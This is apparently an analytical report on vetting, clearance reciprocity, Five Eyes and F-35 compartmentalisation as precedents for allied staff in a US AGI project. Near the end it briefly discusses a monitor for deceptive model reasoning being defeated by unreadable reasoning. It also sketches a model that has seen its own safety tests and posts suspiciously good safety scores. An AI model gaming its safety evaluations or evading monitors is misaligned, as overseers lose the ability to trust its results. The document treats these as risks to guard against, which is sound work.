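Some critics objected that the order treated Britain like an adversary. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, made the criticism most relevant to staffing. Within hours of the announcement, he predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order lasted 18 days, which is too short to test his prediction well.

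The episode shows that a sudden nationality rule is hard to apply to a product with hundreds of millions of users. A classified project would have far less trouble, because it would know the citizenship of all its staff before they started. The more useful lesson for such a project is that if a laboratory depends on its own AI to write most of its code, engineers who are barred from the newest model can't do their jobs properly, even if they keep their office and computer access. A project that admits allied staff would have to decide in advance which models they may use.

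### The calls to scrutinise foreign employees

The OpenAI recorder case revived the issue in the autumn. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, called weak federal oversight of AI companies a national security threat, and the group warned that their foreign employees could expose sensitive information. Mint reported her argument that a spy doesn't need to steal a whole model, because knowing what a company is working on and who its partners are is also valuable. She is right, and the recordings prosecutors describe in the OpenAI case would be an example. But her point applies equally to American employees.

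Nvidia was the only company that responded to Kremer in that report, and on a different matter. She had also called for scrutiny of its chief executive's contacts with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and Nvidia said the contacts were not unusual.

Nowrasteh had already answered such demands more directly in 2021, concluding that the harm from foreign-born spies didn't justify broad measures such as a ban on immigration from China, but that the government should go on excluding individuals who posed a threat. But he based this on the costs of ordinary espionage, and the theft of one AGI could do far more harm. His paper cites research on East Germany, whose industry gained a good deal from spying on the West, mostly through a few very valuable pieces of information. The average cost per spy is a poor guide if a single theft could do most of the damage.

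For the example project, I would require U.S. citizenship by default for the few dozen people who handle the full weights or the most valuable training methods, and let a senior official approve named exceptions. This would have few drawbacks if enough qualified Americans were available for those jobs. Foreign nationals in other jobs should be investigated more closely, with more attention to their current ties than to their birthplace. That would require changing the present rules, because a Limited Access Authorization allows access only up to Secret.

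Managers would need to watch for signs that the policy was doing harm. If staff suddenly report fewer foreign contacts, they may be hiding them for fear of losing their jobs. If naturalised citizens wait much longer for clearances than US-born colleagues with similar ties, adjudicators may be judging birthplace after all. Managers might also become less vigilant about anyone who meets the citizenship requirement. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst and great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell, would have met it, yet he and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years without payment.

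## Relying on an ally's clearances and secrecy rules

American investigators can't easily check the background of someone who grew up in Seoul or Oslo, so for most of the ally's 200 staff the project would have to rely on the ally's own checks. Under clearance reciprocity, one government accepts another's vetting of a person without repeating it. This is one step in the procedure US officials use to give secrets to foreigners. Its weakness is that the United States receives the ally's conclusion about a person but usually not the evidence for it.

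### How a secret reaches an ally

The two governments first sign a security agreement. The Department of Defense directive *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets out the minimum terms. The ally must protect American secrets about as well as the United States does, use them only for the agreed purpose, report any suspected compromise promptly, and let American security experts visit. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule on industrial security, the United States publishes no full list of these agreements because some governments want the existence of their agreements kept confidential.

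An authorized official then decides whether a particular secret may go to that government. The disclosure must fit US foreign policy, bring the United States at least equal value in return and include only what the purpose requires. Officials also need evidence that the ally can protect the secret, such as a CIA risk assessment or a report from a visiting survey team.

For advanced technology, the directive also requires officials to judge that a compromise wouldn't be an unreasonable risk to the US military position, "regardless of the intended recipient", so an ally's good record doesn't help. This test would be hard for an AGI project to pass. The full model weights would probably fail, though the plans for a cooling system would probably pass.

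The directive also bars American negotiators from promising or even implying access before an official has approved it, so they couldn't trade training methods for the ally's site and get approval later. If a company still owned the methods, the government would ordinarily need the company's consent too.

These are the Pentagon's rules, and a reviewer should check for later changes. An intelligence agency would follow the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, which has similar tests. Sharing nuclear weapon data requires a separate agreement under the Atomic Energy Act.

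Next, officials mark the document to show who may read it. NOFORN forbids release to any foreigner, including permanent residents, according to the Department of Defense's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*. REL TO allows release to the countries listed after it, so cleared Australians could read a document marked SECRET//REL TO USA, AUS. ORCON (originator controlled) means readers must ask the agency that produced the information before passing it on.

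Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), a document takes the most restrictive marking of any paragraph in it. One NOFORN paragraph in a 50-page design document would therefore keep the whole document from the allied engineers unless someone prepared a separate version. ODNI's *ICD 403*, the directive on sharing intelligence abroad, directs agencies to keep restrictive markings to a minimum, but a busy engineer has little reason to risk choosing a less restrictive one. If most of a joint team's notes became NOFORN, its American members would probably start explaining them aloud to their allied colleagues, and there would be no record of what they had disclosed.

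The allied reader also needs a security assurance, which is a written statement from their government that they hold the necessary clearance, have approval to see the information and will follow American security requirements. American officials check it directly with that government rather than relying on a certificate the reader brings.

Under a security assurance, the project might be able to show more to a researcher whom an ally vouched for than to one whom Americans had investigated themselves. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Pentagon's vetting agency, DCSA, confirms that a Limited Access Authorization allows access only up to Secret, even after an American investigation. But a foreigner who represents an allied government can see Top Secret material if officials have approved its release to that government and the government has cleared the person to that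 level.

Finally, the ally must not pass the information to a third country, company or person without written American permission. It must not even acknowledge having it. No court enforces these rules between governments, so Washington's main remedy is to share less in future. That is a serious penalty for an ally that wants next month's intelligence, but less serious for one that already has the training method it wanted.

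### Britain vouches for Klaus Fuchs

The Manhattan Project relied on an assurance of this kind, and the assurance failed badly. Klaus Fuchs had been a communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. The German consulate told the British police about his politics, but officials discounted the information because it came from the Gestapo. In 1941, when Fuchs was about to join Britain's secret atomic research, the security service MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had attracted attention for his political activities. The chief constable replied that Fuchs had not, and that Fuchs's professor, Rudolf Peierls, vouched for him.

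*The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, on the historical blog Coldspur, finds that Fuchs started the work in May 1941, before he had full clearance, and that the ministries' carelessness later horrified some MI5 staff. He became a British citizen in 1942. That year he also volunteered his services to the Soviet Union, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, though some historians date his first contact to 1941.

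Fuchs went to the United States with a team of British scientists in 1943. General Groves asked Britain to assure him that it had investigated each of them, and he accepted its assurance. At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked on implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Estimates of how much time he saved the Soviet Union vary, but one or two years is common.

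American codebreakers eventually exposed Klaus Fuchs by reading old Soviet telegrams in the VENONA programme. British police arrested him in February 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), from the British government's history blog.

Britain probably gave the assurance in good faith. To its officials, "cleared" meant they had checked their files and found no allegation they believed. Groves couldn't see the files or learn that they contained an allegation of communism. He later wrote that he didn't know how he could have avoided the mistake without insulting Britain by demanding control over its security.

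Fuchs's case shows that a government can receive an ally's assurance about someone without learning how thoroughly the ally checked him. It doesn't show that British vetting was worse than American vetting, since American investigators missed the three other known Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

Canada had a similar case. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist with communist sympathies, joined the joint British and Canadian atomic laboratory in Montreal in 1943 and visited the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago several times. In 1945 he gave Soviet military intelligence a report on atomic research and tiny samples of uranium. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected that September with papers that exposed Nunn May. A British court sentenced Nunn May to ten years in prison in 1946.

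In 1945 Groves refused Nunn May another long visit to Chicago. He didn't suspect Nunn May of spying, but thought he already knew too much about the work there. Limiting what one visitor could learn still protected some secrets, without depending on anyone's vetting.

The Gouzenko inquiry also produced an early clue to Fuchs. In 1946 Canadian police seized an address book with his name in it, but nobody followed it up effectively, and he worked at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, for nearly four more years. So the allies had trouble sharing suspicions about people as well as clearances. Congress also ended most nuclear sharing with Britain in 1946.

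### Should Americans repeat the checks?

Modern vetting is more thorough than a letter to a chief constable, but it still misses spies. In the early 1950s, partly under American pressure, Britain introduced positive vetting, in which investigators actively look into the lives of people in sensitive posts. Geoffrey Prime, who spied on British signals intelligence for the Soviet Union, passed it. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

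Repeating the ally's checks might therefore reduce the risk only a little. Suppose the 200 allied staff leak at five times the American rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. The whole project then has a 59 per cent chance of a leak over three years. If American investigators caught a fifth of the allied staff who would otherwise leak, that chance would fall to 57 per cent, and if they caught half, to 53 per cent. These catch rates are invented, and half is probably optimistic for investigators working in a foreign country.

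An easier approach is to ask the ally for more than a certificate. The project could require the date of each investigation, the questions it covered and any doubts that the ally's officials overruled. It could also ask to read the whole file, with the person's consent, for the few people who would enter the most sensitive compartments. An American who had read the allegation that Fuchs was a communist might still have accepted him, since the Soviet Union was then an ally too, but would have known about the risk.

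Some allies would refuse to share a person's file because of privacy law or because it names informants. The project could then give that person a less sensitive job. The project should also be suspicious if the ally clears all 200 people within a few weeks and rejects nobody.

### Five Eyes

The strongest precedent for giving allies deep access is Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. On 5 March 1946 the United States and Britain signed the agreement now called the UKUSA Agreement, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release* by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The partners extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available*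 (2010).

The agreement reversed the usual presumption that officials withhold a secret until someone approves its release. It covered intercepted foreign messages, codebreaking, translations and knowledge of foreign communications equipment. Each side would share all of this except what the other agreed it could withhold, and both meant to keep such exceptions to a minimum. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) sets out the common rules the partners adopted on who could see the material and how to protect it. Both sides promised not to tell any third party that the agreement existed. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, didn't officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

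Sharing remains the default for much of this material. Electrospaces (2013), a specialist blog on signals intelligence, reports that since 2005 the other four members have automatically had access to American communications intelligence that isn't marked NOFORN.

The members also share staff and buildings. Americans and Australians work together at Pine Gap, a satellite ground station in central Australia, and NSA employees work at Menwith Hill in northern England. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has a deputy director for the Commonwealth, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners*. The ally in the example wants a similar arrangement, with foreign staff inside the organization and some of the equipment on foreign soil.

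Still, default sharing excludes human sources, some covert operations and most nuclear weapon data. During the Iraq war, British and Australian officers complained that they couldn't read reports on American networks that were based partly on their own countries' intelligence. Washington can also reduce a member's access, as it did with New Zealand in 1985 after the country barred ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

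Outsiders can't judge the partnership's security very well. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015) describes such relationships as among the "least publicly documented areas" of American intelligence policy. The public evidence consists mainly of breaches too large or embarrassing to hide.

### Spies and leakers inside the partnership

| Insider | Position | Recipient and period | What they revealed | How it came out |
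| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Prime | British linguist, GCHQ | Soviet Union, 1968–81 | Western interception of Soviet communications | Police arrested him for assaulting girls, and his wife told them about the spying |
| Jeffrey Delisle | Canadian naval intelligence officer | Russia, 2007–11 | Reports from a network that the five countries share | The FBI warned Canada |
| Cameron Ortis | Head of a Canadian police intelligence unit | Targets of police investigations, 2015 | What the police and their partners knew about them | Investigators of an encrypted-phone company found his messages |
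| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer | Soviet Union and Russia, 1985–94 | Soviet citizens who spied for the United States, at least ten of whom were executed | The CIA and FBI investigated the lost sources and his spending |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent | Soviet Union and Russia, 1979–2001, with breaks | Human sources and surveillance methods | The FBI bought a file from a former Russian intelligence officer |
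| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor | Journalists, 2013 | Surveillance programmes | He identified himself |
| Jack Teixeira | Member of the US Air National Guard | Online chat groups, 2022–23 | Reports on the war in Ukraine and on several allies | The documents spread online |

We can't judge who leaks more from three allied cases and four American ones, because these are famous examples rather than a complete count. Adding Kim Philby, the Soviet agent who was British intelligence's liaison officer in Washington from 1949 to 1951, would make the two totals equal. Herbig found 209 American cases up to 2015, but nobody has published a comparable list for the other four members.

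Membership almost certainly increased the number of people who could betray American secrets. If a million Americans and 100,000 people in the other four countries had access to the shared material and were equally likely to leak it, sharing would raise expected leaks by 10 per cent. These headcounts are invented, but the true increase may well be modest because the American intelligence workforce is so much larger than the others.

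The partnership more clearly increases the damage from each allied breach. Delisle, a junior officer in Halifax, could have sold Canada's own naval intelligence without it, but the partnership also let him search reports from five countries and copy them onto a USB stick. Prime's knowledge of Western interception was also more valuable to Moscow because GCHQ worked so closely with the NSA.

Membership made less difference to what the United States lost through American insiders. Ames and Hanssen did their worst damage by naming human sources, whose identities allies do not share by default. But sharing exposed America's allies to American leakers. A British official told a court that files seized from a courier for the journalists reporting on Snowden's material included about 58,000 British intelligence documents. An ally deciding whether to share its secrets with an AGI project could cite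 Snowden and Teixeira as reasonably as Americans cite Fuchs.

The partnership also helps its members catch spies. An FBI warning led Canada to Delisle, and American codebreaking led Britain to Fuchs. A country that didn't share its secrets would have fewer foreign spies to worry about, but it would also get less help finding spies in its own ranks.

Some allied staff may leak because they object to the work. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked an NSA request for British help in bugging United Nations delegates before the Iraq war. She did so because she thought the operation was wrong, and vetting for debts or foreign contacts wouldn't have identified her. Prosecutors later dropped the case against her. In an AGI project, the risk of such leaks would rise if allied staff learned that the United States planned to use the model in a way their own government opposed.

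### What allies held back in 2025 and 2026

Governments in the partnership have recently limited sharing for similar reasons. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Britain reportedly did so because it thought American strikes on the boats broke international law, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). The strikes had killed 83 people by then. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed CNN's report.

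Canada and Colombia may also have stopped or adjusted their intelligence sharing about the boats, according to the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026). In October 2025, the head of Dutch military intelligence publicly worried that the United States might use shared intelligence to violate human rights. In a 2025 report, Denmark's military intelligence service described the United States as a potential security risk.

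Washington withheld information from its partners too. It briefly suspended intelligence support to Ukraine in March 2025. That August, CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had ordered agencies not to share information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with foreign governments, including the other Five Eyes members. In 2026 the United States attacked Iran, reportedly without warning its NATO allies. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026), an opinion article, lists the June ban on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models among the reasons for European distrust.

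By June 2026, members of Congress were trying to protect intelligence cooperation with the Five Eyes and Japan, according to Intelligence Online's *US Congress pushes for more Indo-Pacific intelligence sharing* (2026). In September, the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) reported that allies were moving towards greater autonomy in intelligence.

It is hard to tell how far trust has fallen. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials and from commentators who dislike the administration's policy. The reported limits mostly concern particular subjects, and no member is known to have left Five Eyes. Even the Atlantic Council's earlier article, which is critical of Washington, doesn't describe the shift as a sea change.

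The limits still matter for an AGI project. If Britain, as close an ally as the United States has, would withhold intelligence over strikes on boats, an ally could plausibly recall its 200 engineers over a military use of AGI. The agreement should therefore state what the project may use the model for and what happens to the work if one side objects. American negotiators will dislike this, although the United States limits how allies use its own secrets.

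Distrust could also delay the reporting of leaks. A security agreement obliges the ally to report a suspected compromise promptly, but an ally that expects to lose its access may investigate quietly first. The project could make such delays less likely by reserving its harshest penalties for deliberate spying and concealment. For example, an ally that found a Russian agent among its staff and reported it the same day would keep its places on the project.

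Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that US agencies have become slower to share intelligence with Congress and each other since Trump returned to office, and have sometimes stopped for a while. Their eight sources include current and former officials. If that is right, the US official who decides whether an ally can protect a secret may not see everything the CIA or FBI knows about that ally.

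### How far the precedent carries over

Five Eyes shows that several countries can share valuable secrets for 80 years and find it worthwhile despite serious breaches. But most of what they share is a continuing flow of intelligence. A stolen report about a Russian submarine is less useful a month later, when the submarine has moved and the partners have new reports. Delisle sold Russia secrets for more than four years, and the partnership could still change its procedures and carry on. If a rival stole model weights, changing procedures afterward would not stop it from using them.

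Wartime codebreaking is a closer comparison. Britain and the United States shared Ultra, the intelligence from breaking German codes, although one convincing leak to Berlin might have led Germany to change its ciphers and cut off much of that intelligence. Thousands of people worked on it at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and Germany never found out. But the Soviet Union did, because John Cairncross, who worked there, gave it decrypted messages. The Allies were lucky that he was spying for a country that was also fighting Germany, and an AGI project whose main rival is China couldn't count on similar luck.

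The precedent therefore best supports the 20 oversight seats, because overseers would receive a flow of plans, test results and warnings, much of which would soon go out of date. The precedent gives weaker support for giving researchers access to the most valuable training methods, which might stay useful for years, and almost none for giving an ally the weights.

Five Eyes also includes only four of the eight countries that Forethought would invite to join the United States as founders. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, have their own security arrangements with Washington, but not the same long history of common rules and shared staff.

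A project could try to build some of that history before it shares anything vital. It might give the ally's staff a year of useful but less sensitive work, such as testing older models, and see how well their government reports small incidents. If 200 people work for a year and the government reports no lost badges or misdirected emails, it is probably failing to report such incidents.

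## Dividing the work so that each ally sees only its part

Some risk will remain however carefully the ally vets its 200 staff, and the project can contain it by limiting what each person learns. Compartments reduce what a leaker can take, though they don't make anyone less likely to leak. Suppose the example project divides its 2,000 staff and its secrets evenly among ten compartments. At the working leak rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance that a given compartment leaks within three years is only about 6 per cent, although the chance of a leak somewhere in the project is still 45 per cent.

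That calculation assumes people learn nothing outside their own compartment. The best-known attempt to run a joint programme this way is the F-35, a stealth fighter the United States developed with allied money while keeping the most sensitive technology to itself.

### Who holds what in the F-35 programme

Lockheed Martin makes the F-35. Eight countries helped the United States pay to develop it: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. Britain, the only partner in the top tier, put in about $2 billion. Turkey's first commitment was $175 million, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*.

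| Layer | What allies do or hold | What the United States keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft and parts | Their factories make components, and their air forces own and fly the jets | Control of the overall design |
| Software | A version that runs on their jets | The source code |
| Mission data | Their officers help write the files for their own jets | The laboratories, which are on American soil |
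| Maintenance | Their jets' reports, and a share of a common pool of spare parts | The system that collects the reports |

Source code is the text that programmers write and can change. Allies get only the compiled version, which a computer can run but people can't easily read or alter.

The F-35's computers use a library called mission data to recognise particular radars and missiles. In 2020, Australia and Britain opened a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to write theirs. Before a flight, ground staff load the finished files onto the aircraft from a portable hard drive (The Diplomat's *Australia and UK Open F-35 Reprogramming Laboratory in US*, 2020). Canadian officers joined the laboratory later (King's *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*). An American unit at the same base develops and tests mission data for other countries, and the 11 listed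 in the U.S. Air Force's *F-35 PSC* pay the whole cost.

This layer is the most useful for an AGI project to copy. Allies can adapt the jet to the threats they care about without seeing the code that processes the data. But their hosts can learn which threats worry them most.

Data on the condition of the jets' parts also flows to the United States, through a network called ALIS that the Pentagon has been replacing with one called ODIN. Some partners worried that this data would reveal how and where they flew the jets, and the programme later paid for software that lets a country filter its data before sending it.

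Israel, the best-known exception, has more freedom than other foreign users. It wasn't one of the eight partners, but it negotiated the right to install its own electronic warfare and communications equipment and to do more of its own maintenance. Its software runs on top of Lockheed's, roughly as an app runs on a phone, so Israel can add to the system without seeing inside it. Like the other foreign users, it doesn't have the source code. It is also on the US Air Force's list of countries that pay for help with mission data.

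### Britain's demand for the source code

Britain wanted what it called operational sovereignty, the ability to maintain and upgrade its F-35s without American involvement. In December 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, threatened to cancel a £12 billion order. A blog post, *U.S. Refuses to Hand Over Fighter Source Code to UK* (jeremy, 2006), reports that he told the *Daily Telegraph* that without control of the software, the Americans could effectively switch the jets off without warning. The two governments had reportedly reached an agreement on technology that August (Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*). Britain signed up to the production phase later in December, after further assurances.

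Three years later Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, said that no partner would get the source code (Wolf, 2009, *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes*). The United States would instead set up a facility to develop the software and distribute upgrades. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) quotes Schreiber as saying, "Nobody's happy with it completely".

Britain's defence ministry replied that it was confident of receiving the data it needed for operational sovereignty, and that this was still the basis of the 2006 agreements (Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*). Both governments could be right if the data Britain needed didn't include the source code. Britain stayed in the programme and bought the jets.

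Threatening to leave therefore didn't get even Britain, the largest partner, into the core, probably because it had no equally good aircraft to buy instead. An ally with a site or researchers that the AGI project couldn't replace would have more bargaining power. The project could avoid three years of ambiguity by listing in the agreement which files and tools the ally will and won't receive.

### The "kill switch" worry of 2025

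Drayson's fear returned in March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers across Europe asked whether Washington could disable an ally's F-35s remotely, according to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (2025). The F-35 programme office denied it, and Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the office as saying "There is no kill switch." Canada and Portugal were publicly reconsidering their fighter plans at the time.

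Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft", according to OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025). The Swiss defence department said nobody could block its jets from outside and that it needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence. TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch.

Critics answered that Washington doesn't need a kill switch to ground an ally's F-35s. The jets depend on upgrades that the United States controls, and delaying them could eventually ground a fleet, according to an analyst in Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025). Spare parts are a similar weakness. Between May and November 2018, F-35s were unable to fly nearly 30 per cent of the time because they lacked parts, according to GAO's *F-35 Aircraft Sustainment* (2019). Those shortages were unintended, so a deliberate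 cut-off would probably do more, though it would take weeks or months to have its full effect.

An ally that used a finished AGI over a network would depend on the United States more than an F-35 owner does. The jet can keep flying for a while on the parts and data already in the hangar, but the ally would lose access to a model on American computers as soon as Washington cut the connection. This gives the ally another reason to want its own copy of the weights.

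### Thefts from contractors

Most of the publicly known F-35 thefts took place in the United States. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders, apparently from China, had copied several terabytes of data on the jet (*Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project*). They reportedly missed the most sensitive files, which were on computers with no internet connection (Computerworld, *Hackers break into Pentagon fighter jet project*).

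The Washington Free Beacon, however, reported on a National Security Agency slide, later published by *Der Spiegel*, that attributes to China the theft of more than 50 terabytes from American defence and government networks, including secrets of the F-35's radar and engine. The data came from many programmes, and the slide may describe several intrusions. But if the slide is accurate, either the isolated computers didn't hold everything important or a thief reached them.

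Su Bin, a Chinese national, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to steal plans for the F-35 and other aircraft. He worked with Chinese military officers who hacked into American contractors' networks, and he received 46 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*).

Allies lost data too. In 2001 a thief in London took a British officer's laptop that held details of the F-35's progress, though the defence ministry later recovered it (The Conversation's *Hacking the secrets of Australia's Joint Strike Fighter*). In July 2016 a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of files on the F-35, other American aircraft and Australian warships from a small Australian aerospace firm. iTnews' *Hacked Aussie Defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* reported that the firm was four levels of subcontracting below the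 main contractors and that one person ran all its computers. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the data was commercially sensitive but unclassified.

The theft reported in 2009 was on the order of a hundred times larger than the Australian one, but American firms held far more of the data, so the difference doesn't show that they are less careful. The compartments probably limited the loss in Australia, because a firm so far down the chain had no classified designs to lose. But nobody in Washington or Canberra seems to have been watching that firm closely. An AGI project should know every subcontractor that holds its files and be able to refuse any of them.

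### Turkey's removal

In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials objected that operating the S-400 near F-35s for long enough could enable it to recognise them (U.S. Department of Defense, *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019)). Turkey disputed this and proposed a joint technical group, which Washington rejected. The first shipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later Washington announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. Turkish staff lost access to the programme office, and pilots and mechanics in training had until 31 July to go home (AIN, *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019)).

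The Pentagon put the American cost of moving the supply chain at $500 million to $600 million, compared with $9 billion of work that Turkey would lose (Breaking Defense (2019)). This roughly 16-fold gap exaggerates how much more Turkey would lose. The $9 billion is revenue over the life of the programme rather than a one-off cost like the American figure, and Turkish firms would have spent much of it on wages and materials.

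Replacing the suppliers was also slow. Turkish firms made 937 parts, and about 400 had no other manufacturer. The Pentagon planned to finish replacing the firms by March 2020. That May, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) reported that the programme had found new sources for 1,005 parts, by GAO's higher count, but that 15 key parts were not yet being produced fast enough. Turkish factories went on filling existing orders into 2022.

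Turkey kept little of what the programme was meant to protect. No F-35 reached the country, and six that Lockheed built for it are still in storage in the United States. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the Turks had "no critical documentation that we are concerned about", according to TWZ's *Here's The Pentagon's Roadmap For Booting Turkey Out Of The F-35 Program* (2019). Outsiders can't check that claim, and she had a strong incentive to make it.

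But Turkey kept its factories and the people who had learned to make centre fuselages and cockpit displays. Turkish Aerospace, which built some of those fuselages, has since developed its own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in 2024. It is hard to say how much the F-35 work helped, since the company had also built F-16s and the KAAN still uses American engines.

On 1 December 2026 President Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400 and would get the F-35 (The Times of Israel, *Trump says Turkey agreed to scrap Russian S-400s*, 2026). US law still requires officials to certify that the Russian system has gone, and restoring Turkey's role as a manufacturer would take a separate agreement, according to Bianet.

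Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 program is mostly an encouraging precedent for the AGI project, because Turkey left after 17 years as a partner without the jet or its source code. But the danger that led to the expulsion was that a Russian radar might observe the finished jet in ordinary use. Dividing the design work doesn't prevent that kind of loss, and an AGI model that answers questions is exposed in a similar way.

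### Which parts of an AGI project can be cut off

An ally can do useful work in isolation if it can hand over a finished product and doesn't need to know how the project uses it. Four kinds of work come close:

| Work | What the ally's people need | What they might infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supply | Specifications and delivery dates | The project's size, and perhaps the kind of model |
| Evaluation | The model's answers, or only its scores | How capable the model is |
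| Data | Instructions on what to collect | Which skills the project is training |
| Safety research on smaller models | Public or older models | Which weaknesses worry the project |

**Chip supply** is the easiest work to divide, because chipmakers already work this way. A custom chip would reveal more about the model than a standard one, since its design has to suit the model's calculations.

**Evaluation** can follow the example of the mission-data laboratory. Allied specialists could write tests for, say, cyberattack skills, and Americans could run them and return the scores. With only the scores, the allied team would find it hard to tell a weak model from a faulty test, so it would usually need to read at least some of the model's answers. It could read them in a room on American soil, with a limit on queries.

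Data work reveals more than it seems to. If the project orders 50,000 chemistry problems with answers that a computer can check, the supplier can guess that the project is using trial and error to train a model to reason about chemistry. The project could split the order among several suppliers and add decoy requests, but it would have to pay for the decoys.

**Safety research** is attractive because allied researchers could do much of it on models that anyone can download. But it is hard to know whether the results carry over to the classified models. Suppose the allied team builds a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. If the core team then adopts a training method that makes the model reason in a form people can't read, the monitor becomes useless. The core team must either reveal something about the new method or let the allied researchers continue with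 work that no longer applies.

The training run is much harder to divide. A cockpit display is a separate object with a known shape and known connections, so a factory can make it without the rest of the jet. In a training run, the data, the learning method and the software that links the chips all affect each other. If the model suddenly stops improving, the cause could be in any of them, and an engineer who can see only one may not find it. So some people need access to more than one compartment, and their work ends up in a single file of weights.

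The project can keep this core small. At the working rate, 50 people would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of a leak over three years. Adding five allied researchers who leak at five times that rate would raise the chance to about 2.2 per cent. That is still low, but the five would add half as much risk as the other 50 combined, which is worth accepting only if they are clearly better than the Americans available.

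The project can also limit what an ally's agents could reach by concentrating the rest of the 200 in a few compartments. If the ally had planted ten agents among them, an even spread over all ten compartments could put one in each. The same ten agents could directly reach only three-tenths of the secrets if the project confined the 200 to three compartments. However, an even spread might seem fairer, and it would help them work with American colleagues.

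An AI assistant that searches the whole organization's files, like those many companies give their staff, could undo this division of work. The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan suggest how an insider might use one. Each of the project's assistants would need the same restrictions as the person using it, so the project couldn't train one assistant on every compartment's documents and give it to everybody.

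### The price of compartments

General Groves of the Manhattan Project wrote in his memoir that compartmentalization was "the very heart of security". Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to relax it there so that scientists from different groups could discuss their problems. This probably helped the laboratory solve the implosion problem sooner, but it also let Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, learn more than he otherwise would have.

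The most obvious drawback of compartments is delay. If they slow the example project by 10 per cent, 36 months of work takes 40. That four-month delay would use up more than half of the seven-month American lead that Epoch AI estimated. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the lead the project would otherwise lose to theft, which nobody knows.

Separate teams also repeat each other's work. Two groups may spend a month on an idea that a third has already found useless, because failed experiments are also secret. Since a partner can leave, as Turkey did, the project would want a second supplier for anything important and would have to pay for both.

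Partners are also slow to pass on warnings. An unnamed partner organization knew about the intrusion at the Australian firm in July 2016 but didn't tell Australia's cyber agency until November, because its own legal and regulatory procedures took that long. An attacker in an AGI project's network could do a lot in four months.

The most worrying risk of dividing the work is a safety problem that nobody sees in full. The Manhattan Project came close to one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where its factories enriched uranium. Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and found workers storing uranium solution in a way that could have started a chain reaction. In the physicist Richard Feynman's later account, senior people at the plant knew how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water, which slows the neutrons down. The army had kept the physics from the people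 handling the material. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it and told him to say that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The danger was real, although Feynman liked a good story and told this one decades later.

Something similar could happen in an AGI project. The data team might notice that the model has seen descriptions of its own safety tests, the evaluation team might record unusually good safety scores, and network engineers might log a few strange requests from the training cluster. Each team could reasonably dismiss its own observation, but someone who saw all three would stop the run.

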